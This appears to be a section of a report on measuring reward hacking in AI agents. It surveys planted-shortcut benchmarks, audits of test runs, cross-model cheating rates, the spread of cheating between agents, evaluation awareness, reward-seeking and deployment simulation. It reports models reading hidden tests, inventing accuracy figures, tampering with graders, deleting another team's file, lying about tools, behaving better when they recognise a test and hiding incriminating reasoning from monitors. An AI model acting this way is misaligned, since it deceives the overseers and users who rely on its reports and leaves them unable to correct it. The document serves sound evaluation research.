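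*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. A script copies each task's reference solution and tests into a folder called "admin", and monitoring software logs any access to the files. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5 per cent of tasks, GLM-5.2 in 44.9 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7 per cent. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions cut the rate to 15.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0 per cent for GLM-5.2, but Gemini's rose to 59.8 per cent. With this instruction, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run, which means many models hacked before honest attempts had failed.

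The paper describes its rates as a lower bound on hacking, because the monitor covers only the planted folder and misses any other exploit. The rates may also overstate misconduct, since a model can open a file without copying from it. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The notice in the folder explains what the files are for but does not forbid reading them.

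Other testers plant shortcuts in different kinds of work. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) asks agents to improve a machine-learning model and measures whether they fake progress by tampering with the evaluation or using leaked data. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turns the AI Safety Gridworlds, a classic set of small puzzles for reinforcement-learning systems, into text tasks for language models. An assessor should choose shortcuts that resemble those the model will meet in use, because results for one kind of shortcut don't predict results for another.

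### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* copies common weaknesses of public benchmarks, such as leaving the grader's files where the agent can read them. Depending on the task, the agent processes data and trains a model on it, investigates faults in logs, speeds up code or reconstructs records from several files. A program outside the agent's environment then recomputes the correct result, and a rule-based check searches the log of the agent's run for six kinds of exploit, including leaked answers, tampering and fabricated intermediate steps. A correct answer can still count as a hack. In one task, the agent had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps without cheating. o3 took two steps because it found an index meant for the grader and copied the identifiers from it.

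Rates for the 13 models ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, R1-Zero was supposed to train a model but found that the checking script never opened the model file, so it submitted an empty file and invented accuracy figures.

The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share the same architecture and initial training. V3 was then trained mainly to imitate example answers, while R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning. V3 hacked in 0.6 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). The gap appears in all four kinds of task. The intervals are consistent with roughly 2 and 38 hacks in 275 cases, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, although V3's exact rate is uncertain.

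The cause is less clear. R1-Zero had much more reinforcement learning than V3, but it also lacked the supervised training that may have taught V3 to follow the intended procedure, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The two Claude models that never hacked were also trained with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't inevitably lead to high rates of hacking. An assessor can reasonably treat heavy reinforcement learning as a warning sign, but can't use it to predict the rate.

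A model that scores zero on this benchmark may still hack when tasks are harder. A harder version of each task keeps the same shortcuts but requires more honest work, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The hack rate rose on the harder versions for all 13 models, from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from 0 to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's increase alone could be due to chance, but chance doesn't explain an increase in all 13 models. Rates also jumped when a workflow reached its fifth step, the first whose result the agent couldn't check for itself. Tests made up of short, easy tasks therefore tend to understate hacking in long, difficult ones.

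To check the automatic rules, the benchmark's creator read 50 runs that the rules had flagged and 50 that they had not. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged ones contained a hack. But with so small a sample, the rules could have missed enough hacks to raise the average hack rate from the measured 6.5 per cent to 11 or 12 per cent. Reading the models' reasoning would not have solved the problem, because 28 per cent of hacks by models with visible reasoning came without any explicit justification. In the other 72 per cent, the models often presented the exploit as a sensible way to save time.

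### Reviewing ordinary tasks

A tester can also run an existing benchmark unchanged and check the records of the runs for cheating. This can reveal exploits that nobody planned, but someone then has to work out what each model did.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, each under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 per cent of tasks, but 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating, mostly by finding published solutions or reading answers from the test infrastructure. Without those passes, the success rate was 26.1 per cent. NIST had earlier found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of records from the same benchmark, Cybench. The two figures use different denominators and different models, so they don't measure a trend, but they show that an old audit may be a poor guide to how much a new model cheats.

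Telling the models to solve the tasks legitimately reduced cheating, as did a stricter prompt that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 per cent with the ordinary prompt to 8.5 per cent with the strictest one. However, four models cheated more after a warning, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test infrastructure. A tester who checked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

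AISI reviewed cybersecurity runs by five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8 per cent. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. Neither their answers nor their written reasoning revealed every case, so people also checked the runs behind AISI's published capability results.

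Testers can let a model judge handle the obvious cases of gaming and have people review only the doubtful ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in which they could easily edit the tests or hard-code the expected answers. A model judge detected clear cases well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

### Rates for the newest models

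The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), a TechRadar story of 6 December, appears to be based on these results. According to its headline, OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat. The table takes the two GPT-6.2 and two Gemini 4 figures from the tracker and the rest from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

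| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4.0 per cent, almost the same as Opus 5.5. A developer needs the results for each scenario to tell whether a model cheats occasionally across many scenarios or often in a few.

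Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. It funds its public evaluations itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a possible conflict of interest.

Developers' release documents also report improvements, though not always as hack rates. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* finds that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised purchases or bypassing controls, in realistic browsing and office environments. These actions overlap only partly with reward hacking. An agent can invent a test result without buying anything or bypassing a control, so the finding can't replace a count of faked results.

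*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions whether the improvement is real. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out less than two months apart, and the post argues that OpenAI would have needed new techniques to correct serious reward hacking so quickly. This depends on the two models having had similar training, which the post presents only as plausible. Gray Swan's results for GPT-6.2 and Luo and colleagues' finding that GPT-6 Astra had no violations on SWE-bench Pro are better evidence that behaviour in tests has improved. Neither result establishes how the models behave when they don't suspect a test.

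### Agents that see each other's work

A low hack rate for a single agent may not carry over to a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing other agents' work. Of the agents who saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94 per cent cheated.

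Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent further cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. The effect also carried over to new tasks with no shared work to copy, where 70 per cent of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen an empty record. If a developer expects agents to share files or messages, the assessor should put a cheat into the shared record and measure how far it spreads.

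### When a model recognises a test

The main threat to all these numbers is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a small test in November 2026, adding one line stating that the environment was a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The newer version therefore cheated about three fifths as often as the older one without the line, and about an eighth as often with it. Much of the apparent improvement depends on whether the model is told about the test.

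A model may recognise some test runs and not others, in which case the measured rate is a mixture:

measured rate = s · h₁ + (1 − s) · h₀

Let s be the share of runs that the model recognises as tests, h₁ its hack rate in those runs, and h₀ its hack rate in the others. If s is 80 per cent, h₁ is 7 per cent and h₀ is 34 per cent, the measured rate is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 34, or 12.4 per cent. That is little more than a third of the rate in runs that the model takes for real work.

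Fable 5.2 may have cheated less because it was behaving better for a test, but the word "benchmark" also implies something about the rules. Looking up an existing solution is often sensible at work but usually forbidden in a test. An assessor could separate the two explanations by adding a version that states the rule without mentioning a test. If that version lowers the cheating rate just as much, the original instructions were probably unclear. If only the mention of a test lowers it, the low rate is a poor guide to behaviour after release.

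Awareness of being tested can also increase cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. The assessor therefore can't assume that true cheating rates are higher than measured ones, or apply one correction to every model.

The problem is likely to be greatest for models that recognise tests easily. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. Its low rates of gaming on artificial tasks therefore need support from other evidence. Test designers can also leave clues. The notice in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*'s planted folder mentions "benchmark tasks", so any model that reads it before opening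 the other files learns that it is in a test. Removing such clues helps, as does replaying real user conversations, which contain fewer of them.

### Models that work out what the grader wants

Some models may go beyond recognising a test and adapt their behaviour to whatever they think its grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect from behaviour alone, because a reward-seeking model and an honest one act the same whenever the grader rewards honest work.

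*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a project by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tries to distinguish reward-seeking from aiming to do the task well by changing what the model believes. The researchers train the model further on synthetic documents that describe what a grader prefers, then measure how far its behaviour shifts towards that preference. A model that aims only to do the task well should shift little.

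The researchers also trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards and compared it with the original. Apollo Research reports that the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 per cent in the original and 86 per cent in the trained model. The original's shift shows that a model can respond to a grader's supposed wishes even without being specifically trained to hack.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, applies the method to four stages of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. The hypothesis was that the model would become more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader as training continued, because tracking the grader earns a high reward under almost any reward function. Apollo Research concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking over a run. Earlier work on the same run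 had found that the model also mentioned graders more often in its written reasoning as training went on.

The method only works if the documents change the model's beliefs. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes an alternative that takes less work, which is to write the belief directly into the start of the model's reasoning. For example, the reasoning might begin with a reminder that OpenAI's leadership prefers single quotation marks but the grader prefers double ones. This alternative would not work well for a model that thinks about its grader without writing the thought down.

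Reward-seeking limits how far an assessor can generalise from a low hack rate. If a model behaves honestly because it expects a strict grader, it may stop when it expects a careless one. The assessor should therefore repeat some tasks with different information about who will check the work and how closely. A large difference in hack rate between the versions suggests that the low rate depends on the supervision the model expects.

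### What counts as a hack

Hack rates also depend on what the tester counts as a hack. Gray Swan counts tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one of its scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* counts opening a file. A rate of 0.8 per cent under Gray Swan's definition therefore can't be compared directly with a rate of 34.5 per cent under the benchmark's. Results can also vary within a single test. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tried four scenarios on OpenAI and Anthropic models and found that the results were highly sensitive to changes in the prompt.

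In one chess test, for example, GPT-6 Astra used an engine in all 20 games when the prompt said that the model's own ability was being tested, but in none of 5 when the prompt defined "ability". If the wording had made no difference, a split this extreme would occur by chance only about once in 53,000 times. An agent that does most of its work with tools could take "your own ability" to include them, although a human player would plainly not count a computer.

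Labelling all 20 games as cheating would treat a disagreement about a word as evidence of bad character. But the result doesn't prove that the model misunderstood, because it may have guessed what the tester meant and exploited the vague wording until the definition removed the ambiguity. Either way, the 20 games don't measure the model's unaided chess skill. The tester should discard such a score as a measure of skill and decide separately whether it counts against the model's conduct, as in Luo and colleagues' distinction between unearned passes and violations.

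A second version of the task with an explicit rule against the shortcut can help with that decision. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* did this for its planted folder. When the instructions ruled out solution and test files, GPT-5.6 Sol's hack rate fell from 34.5 per cent to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro still accessed the folder in 16.3 per cent of tasks when the instructions named the folder and said not to read its contents, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. Real users won't anticipate every shortcut, so the rate without the rule still matters, and the assessment should give both rates.

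Even an explicit rule can leave a loophole. Under the same ban on reading the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test scripts and reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading them but not running them. Before the test, the tester should write down which actions count as gaming. Two people should label the doubtful cases separately, without knowing which model produced them. For each case, they can record whether a rule forbade the action, whether the action affected the result and whether the model disclosed it.

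Some cases will remain ambiguous, so the assessor can report the hack rate as a range. If 100 runs contain 6 clear hacks and 14 disputed ones, the rate is between 6 and 20 per cent.

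## Simulating deployment to forecast misbehaviour rates

Tests with planted shortcuts can show that a model cheats, but not how often users will encounter the behaviour, because the test tasks are not a sample of ordinary use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations that users had with an earlier model and have an unreleased model write the next reply. After release, they compare the predicted rate of each misbehaviour with the observed one. In their 2026 study, the typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5. But simulation did no better overall than assuming that the rates would not change, and it badly underestimated one form of reward hacking.

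### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent traffic. For each one, keep the conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
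4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grader for each kind, and count. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the rates.

The notation 5.4→5.2 means GPT-5.4 answering conversations that users had with GPT-5.2. The researchers simulate only one reply per conversation, so the method can't capture how users adapt to a new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

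The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data. They excluded business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results describe ordinary chat better than agentic work.

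GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. The other nine are closer to reward hacking, and include misstating what a tool returned and claiming to have finished work the model hadn't done.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The study mainly compares simulation with Challenging Prompts, an older OpenAI test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The test covers nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54 per cent). Three of the older test's six misses were ties on extremism, where its prompts drew no violations from either model. When smaller changes are included, simulation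 was correct in 20 of the 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

None of those 13 cases involves reward hacking. Across all 20 categories, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of the large changes. These forecasts compare one simulated rate with another, so a bias that affects both largely cancels out. For hate speech, for example, simulation underestimated the rate for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but correctly predicted an increase. The simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

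Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 on the symmetric multiplicative measure. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible forecast would correlate well, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's observed rates.

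The table gives the nine non-content categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
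| Confirmation hacking (asking needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Stating that it is being evaluated | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was a clear success, since the rate tripled and simulation predicted almost exactly that. But Williams and colleagues had preregistered, meaning publicly recorded in advance, the claim that simulation would beat the assumption of no change across all 20 categories. They scored each forecast p against the observed share q with

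loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

A lower loss means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. Simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. Randomly flipping the sign of each category's difference in loss would give a result at least as favourable to simulation 66 per cent of the time (p = 0.66), so the data did not support the claim.

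Common misbehaviours dominate this average. If fabricated facts were excluded, simulation would have beaten the no-change forecast, and if lying about tools were excluded, it would have lost by about two and a half times as much. Williams and colleagues point out that simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours simulation, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor in those categories. A developer also doesn't know before release which categories will change that much. Simulation had the smaller error in only three of the nine more stable categories.

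The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts were therefore blinded but not made entirely before deployment. The team later corrected two errors. One had weakened the estimates from Challenging Prompts. The other had listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was.

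| Forecasts | Against no change (p) | Against Challenging Prompts (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, revised simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before release did not significantly beat either alternative. The final result against Challenging Prompts is barely significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the researchers do not call it confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Challenging Prompts was also at a disadvantage in predicting rates. Its prompts are deliberately difficult, so the researchers had to convert its scores into real-world rates by fitting a line through data from just three earlier models in each category.

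### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a form of reward hacking that OpenAI had not seen before. The model used its browser tool as a calculator but behaved as though it had searched the web, which would mislead users. The study doesn't identify what in training caused this.

Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release with conversations from GPT-5 and found that their automated audit would have detected calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser for sums, before release. The old conversations supplied only the users' requests and earlier context, and the new behaviour appeared when GPT-5.1 answered them. This is the method's best result for a vulnerability assessment because nobody had to list the behaviour as a risk first. However, it is a single, fairly common behaviour, detected in hindsight. An audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new type of misbehaviour,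 so that release could not be used to test again whether simulation can find one in advance.

The study's worst forecast was for the same behaviour in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0 per 100,000 replies, and simulation predicted 1.7 for GPT-5.4, so a developer would have expected the problem to shrink. Instead, the rate roughly tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

### An unfaithful environment or different users

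A forecast can fail because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because users of the new model ask for different things. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment as well as GPT-5.2's. If r stands for a rate, the ratio of forecast to outcome splits into two parts:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

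In the first bracket, only the source of the conversations changes, while the model and the simulated environment stay the same. The second bracket compares simulated and real replies to GPT-5.4's own traffic, so it isolates the effect of the environment. The two effects can offset each other. If the environment halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by half, the forecast is 75 per cent of the true rate, which is closer than either effect alone would make it.

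The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the real product's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

Changes in traffic mattered less but were not negligible. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, though updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and now think it would have been better to use the most recent ones.

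This full split needs the new model's real traffic, so it comes too late to help with the release decision. A developer can still check the environment in advance by having the current model respond again to its own past conversations. If a behaviour's simulated rate is far from its known rate, the forecast for the next model deserves little trust.

### Simulating an agent's tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services. The original state of those systems is often gone, and letting an unreleased model loose on live ones could cause the very harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They gave it four aids:

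- the original run, so that an identical command could return an identical result
- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator could run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

The test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time without any of the four aids and 49.5 per cent of the time with all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

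Even if a judge can't tell a simulation from a real session, the model could misbehave more or less often in the simulation. Comparing misbehaviour rates is a more relevant check, and GPT-5.4's rates in simulation were close to those in its real sessions. The original run is a less useful guide when the new model takes a very different approach from the old one, which is likely when the new model is much more capable.

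### Use in release documents

OpenAI began using the method in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its releases, before it published the study. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, still called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. By June, OpenAI was confident enough to present the results as forecasts. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40 per cent more sexual content. It also predicted about 30 per cent fewer cases of misrepresented work. OpenAI used a lenient significance test and did not adjust for the number of categories, so up to about two categories in 20 would have appeared to change even if none had.

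The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. That alone would be weak reassurance given the miss on GPT-5.4, but OpenAI had improved the simulation and reported how faithful it was. When GPT-5.5 answered its own past conversations, the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a formula for judging whether such gaps could be due to chance. By this formula, a twofold gap could be due to chance when the simulated and real samples contain ten cases each. Most of the disallowed-content errors were compatible with chance, but several of the misaligned-behaviour errors were not.

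The fifth step, checking the forecasts, has been less successful. OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. For internal coding work, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulation, and that monitoring of real use showed similar increases in size. It doesn't give the two sets of figures side by side.

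OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Less serious flags fell from 19.46 per cent of tasks with Sol to 13.62 per cent with Astra. Reward hacking was among the categories that declined, but Astra searched for credentials more often. The gap in serious flags is too large to be due to chance. However, the monitor reads the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, which could explain part of the gap.

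### Whether the model can tell

Williams and colleagues tested whether replayed conversations look like tests to a model by giving GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations and between 98.9 and 100 per cent of conventional evaluations, including tests of reward hacking. Many of the mislabelled real conversations involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. The conventional evaluations were usually recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

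That experiment measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it thinks about being tested unprompted. So the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for "metagaming", or thoughts about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model. They found it in 0.12 per cent of real conversations and in 62 to 76 per cent of runs on conventional alignment tests. On all three of the study's measures of awareness, the rate in simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

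The result for GPT-6 Astra is less reassuring. In the simulated coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so their figure isn't directly comparable, and OpenAI reports that metagaming was almost equally common in real and simulated use. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. But this excludes only tasks in which a model put its awareness into words. OpenAI gives more weight to its realism test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time. However, Astra may detect clues that Sol misses.

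### Public conversations for outside assessors

Outside assessors can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 answer 100,000 of these chats. The average error was 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance.

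The old chats can still reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the experiment to five models and found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at close to its real-world rate. But 95 per cent of their forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, a range too wide for most release decisions. For six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled chats had one or two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted only of a greeting.

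Outsiders also rarely see a model's unedited reasoning. In the main study, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the increase was mostly in concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. This makes sense, since it is hard to tell that a model hid its doubts without seeing its reasoning.

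A public data set also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. The agreement may mean only that both methods measure general quality. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. They got almost the same ranking with o3 as the judge, but this doesn't rule out that bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

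### What replayed conversations miss

The method works only for behaviour common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages, so the method would almost certainly miss a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations. OpenAI suggests oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but has not yet tried this.

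Old conversations also can't include requests that people will make only once a model can handle them. The study checked its forecasts against later use only for successive versions of the same chat product. If a new release could access users' bank accounts, for instance, past chats would be little help in predicting how the model would behave with that access. The assessor still needs purpose-built tests for such a feature.

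Errors in the graders are harder to notice, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the measured rate after release. A grader that misses half of all cases will do so both times, so the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. False alarms cause a similar problem. OpenAI says its grader for fabricated facts is known to be imprecise, and that category worsened simulation's results most in the comparison with no change.

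New kinds of misbehaviour are especially hard for graders. To simulate a new kind, OpenAI took real coding sessions with serious misbehaviour and removed the relevant category from its monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95 per cent of the sessions at or above the second-lowest of its four levels of concern, but it rated fewer than half as serious. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read sessions rated serious, so they could have missed most of the misbehaviour.

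## Testing whether the assessment's predictions are right

No published experiment has tested whether the distortion index ranks quality dimensions correctly. Wang and Huang leave validation to future work and suggest experiments that vary the effort budget, the evaluation's coverage, the number of tools and the reward weights. Nadaf proposes deliberately leaving one dimension out of a reward model, scoring that reward model with the *reward-lens* version of the index, and training a policy against it to see whether the predicted dimension gets worse. Nadaf has not run this experiment, and it would be a weak test of the index, because anyone who expects a model to neglect whatever the evaluation leaves out would name the same dimension without calculating the index.

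Lyu and colleagues ran the closest existing test, on a measure called exposure that they use to predict which exploit a model will take up first. They recorded exposure scores before training and compared the resulting predictions with those of simpler rules. A test of the index could follow the same plan.

### Fixing the prediction before training

After seeing the results, an assessor can usually find dimensions and weights that fit them. The assessor should therefore publish the list of dimensions, the index values, the scoring rule and the number of runs in a dated file before training starts.

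The index predicts how far a dimension ends up from its ideal share of effort, not how much it changes during training, so a dimension can improve and still be neglected. In a small experiment, the researcher can construct the ideal for comparison. One reward gives eight measurable qualities their true weights, and a faulty reward changes some of the weights and drops others. Several copies of the same model train on each. The outcome for each dimension is then

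quality under the faulty reward / quality under the true reward

If quality grows with the square root of effort, as in the earlier examples, this ratio is proportional to D, so ranking by it should give the predicted order.

Graders that are not part of the reward have to score every dimension, including those the reward does not cover, without being told the prediction or which reward a model was trained on. A total score is not enough because it can hide a decline in one dimension. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026), the reward for conciseness fell steadily during training while the overall rubric score kept rising. Lyu and colleagues used a rule-based checker that was kept out of the policy's training. They first compared it with a blind hand check of 200 answers, and the two agreed on 195.

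The experiment also needs conditions with a known result, because without them a run with no hacking is hard to interpret. Lyu and colleagues built one judge that accepted every answer written outside the required box, and the policy began to exploit it at step 150. They also included a judge that is almost never fooled, and no run exploited it. Researchers can't score a ranking of exploits if the model never uses one, which can happen even when an exploit is available. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes seven failed attempts to make hacking emerge in a small model, apparently because the exploit added only 0.03 to 0.04 to the reward.

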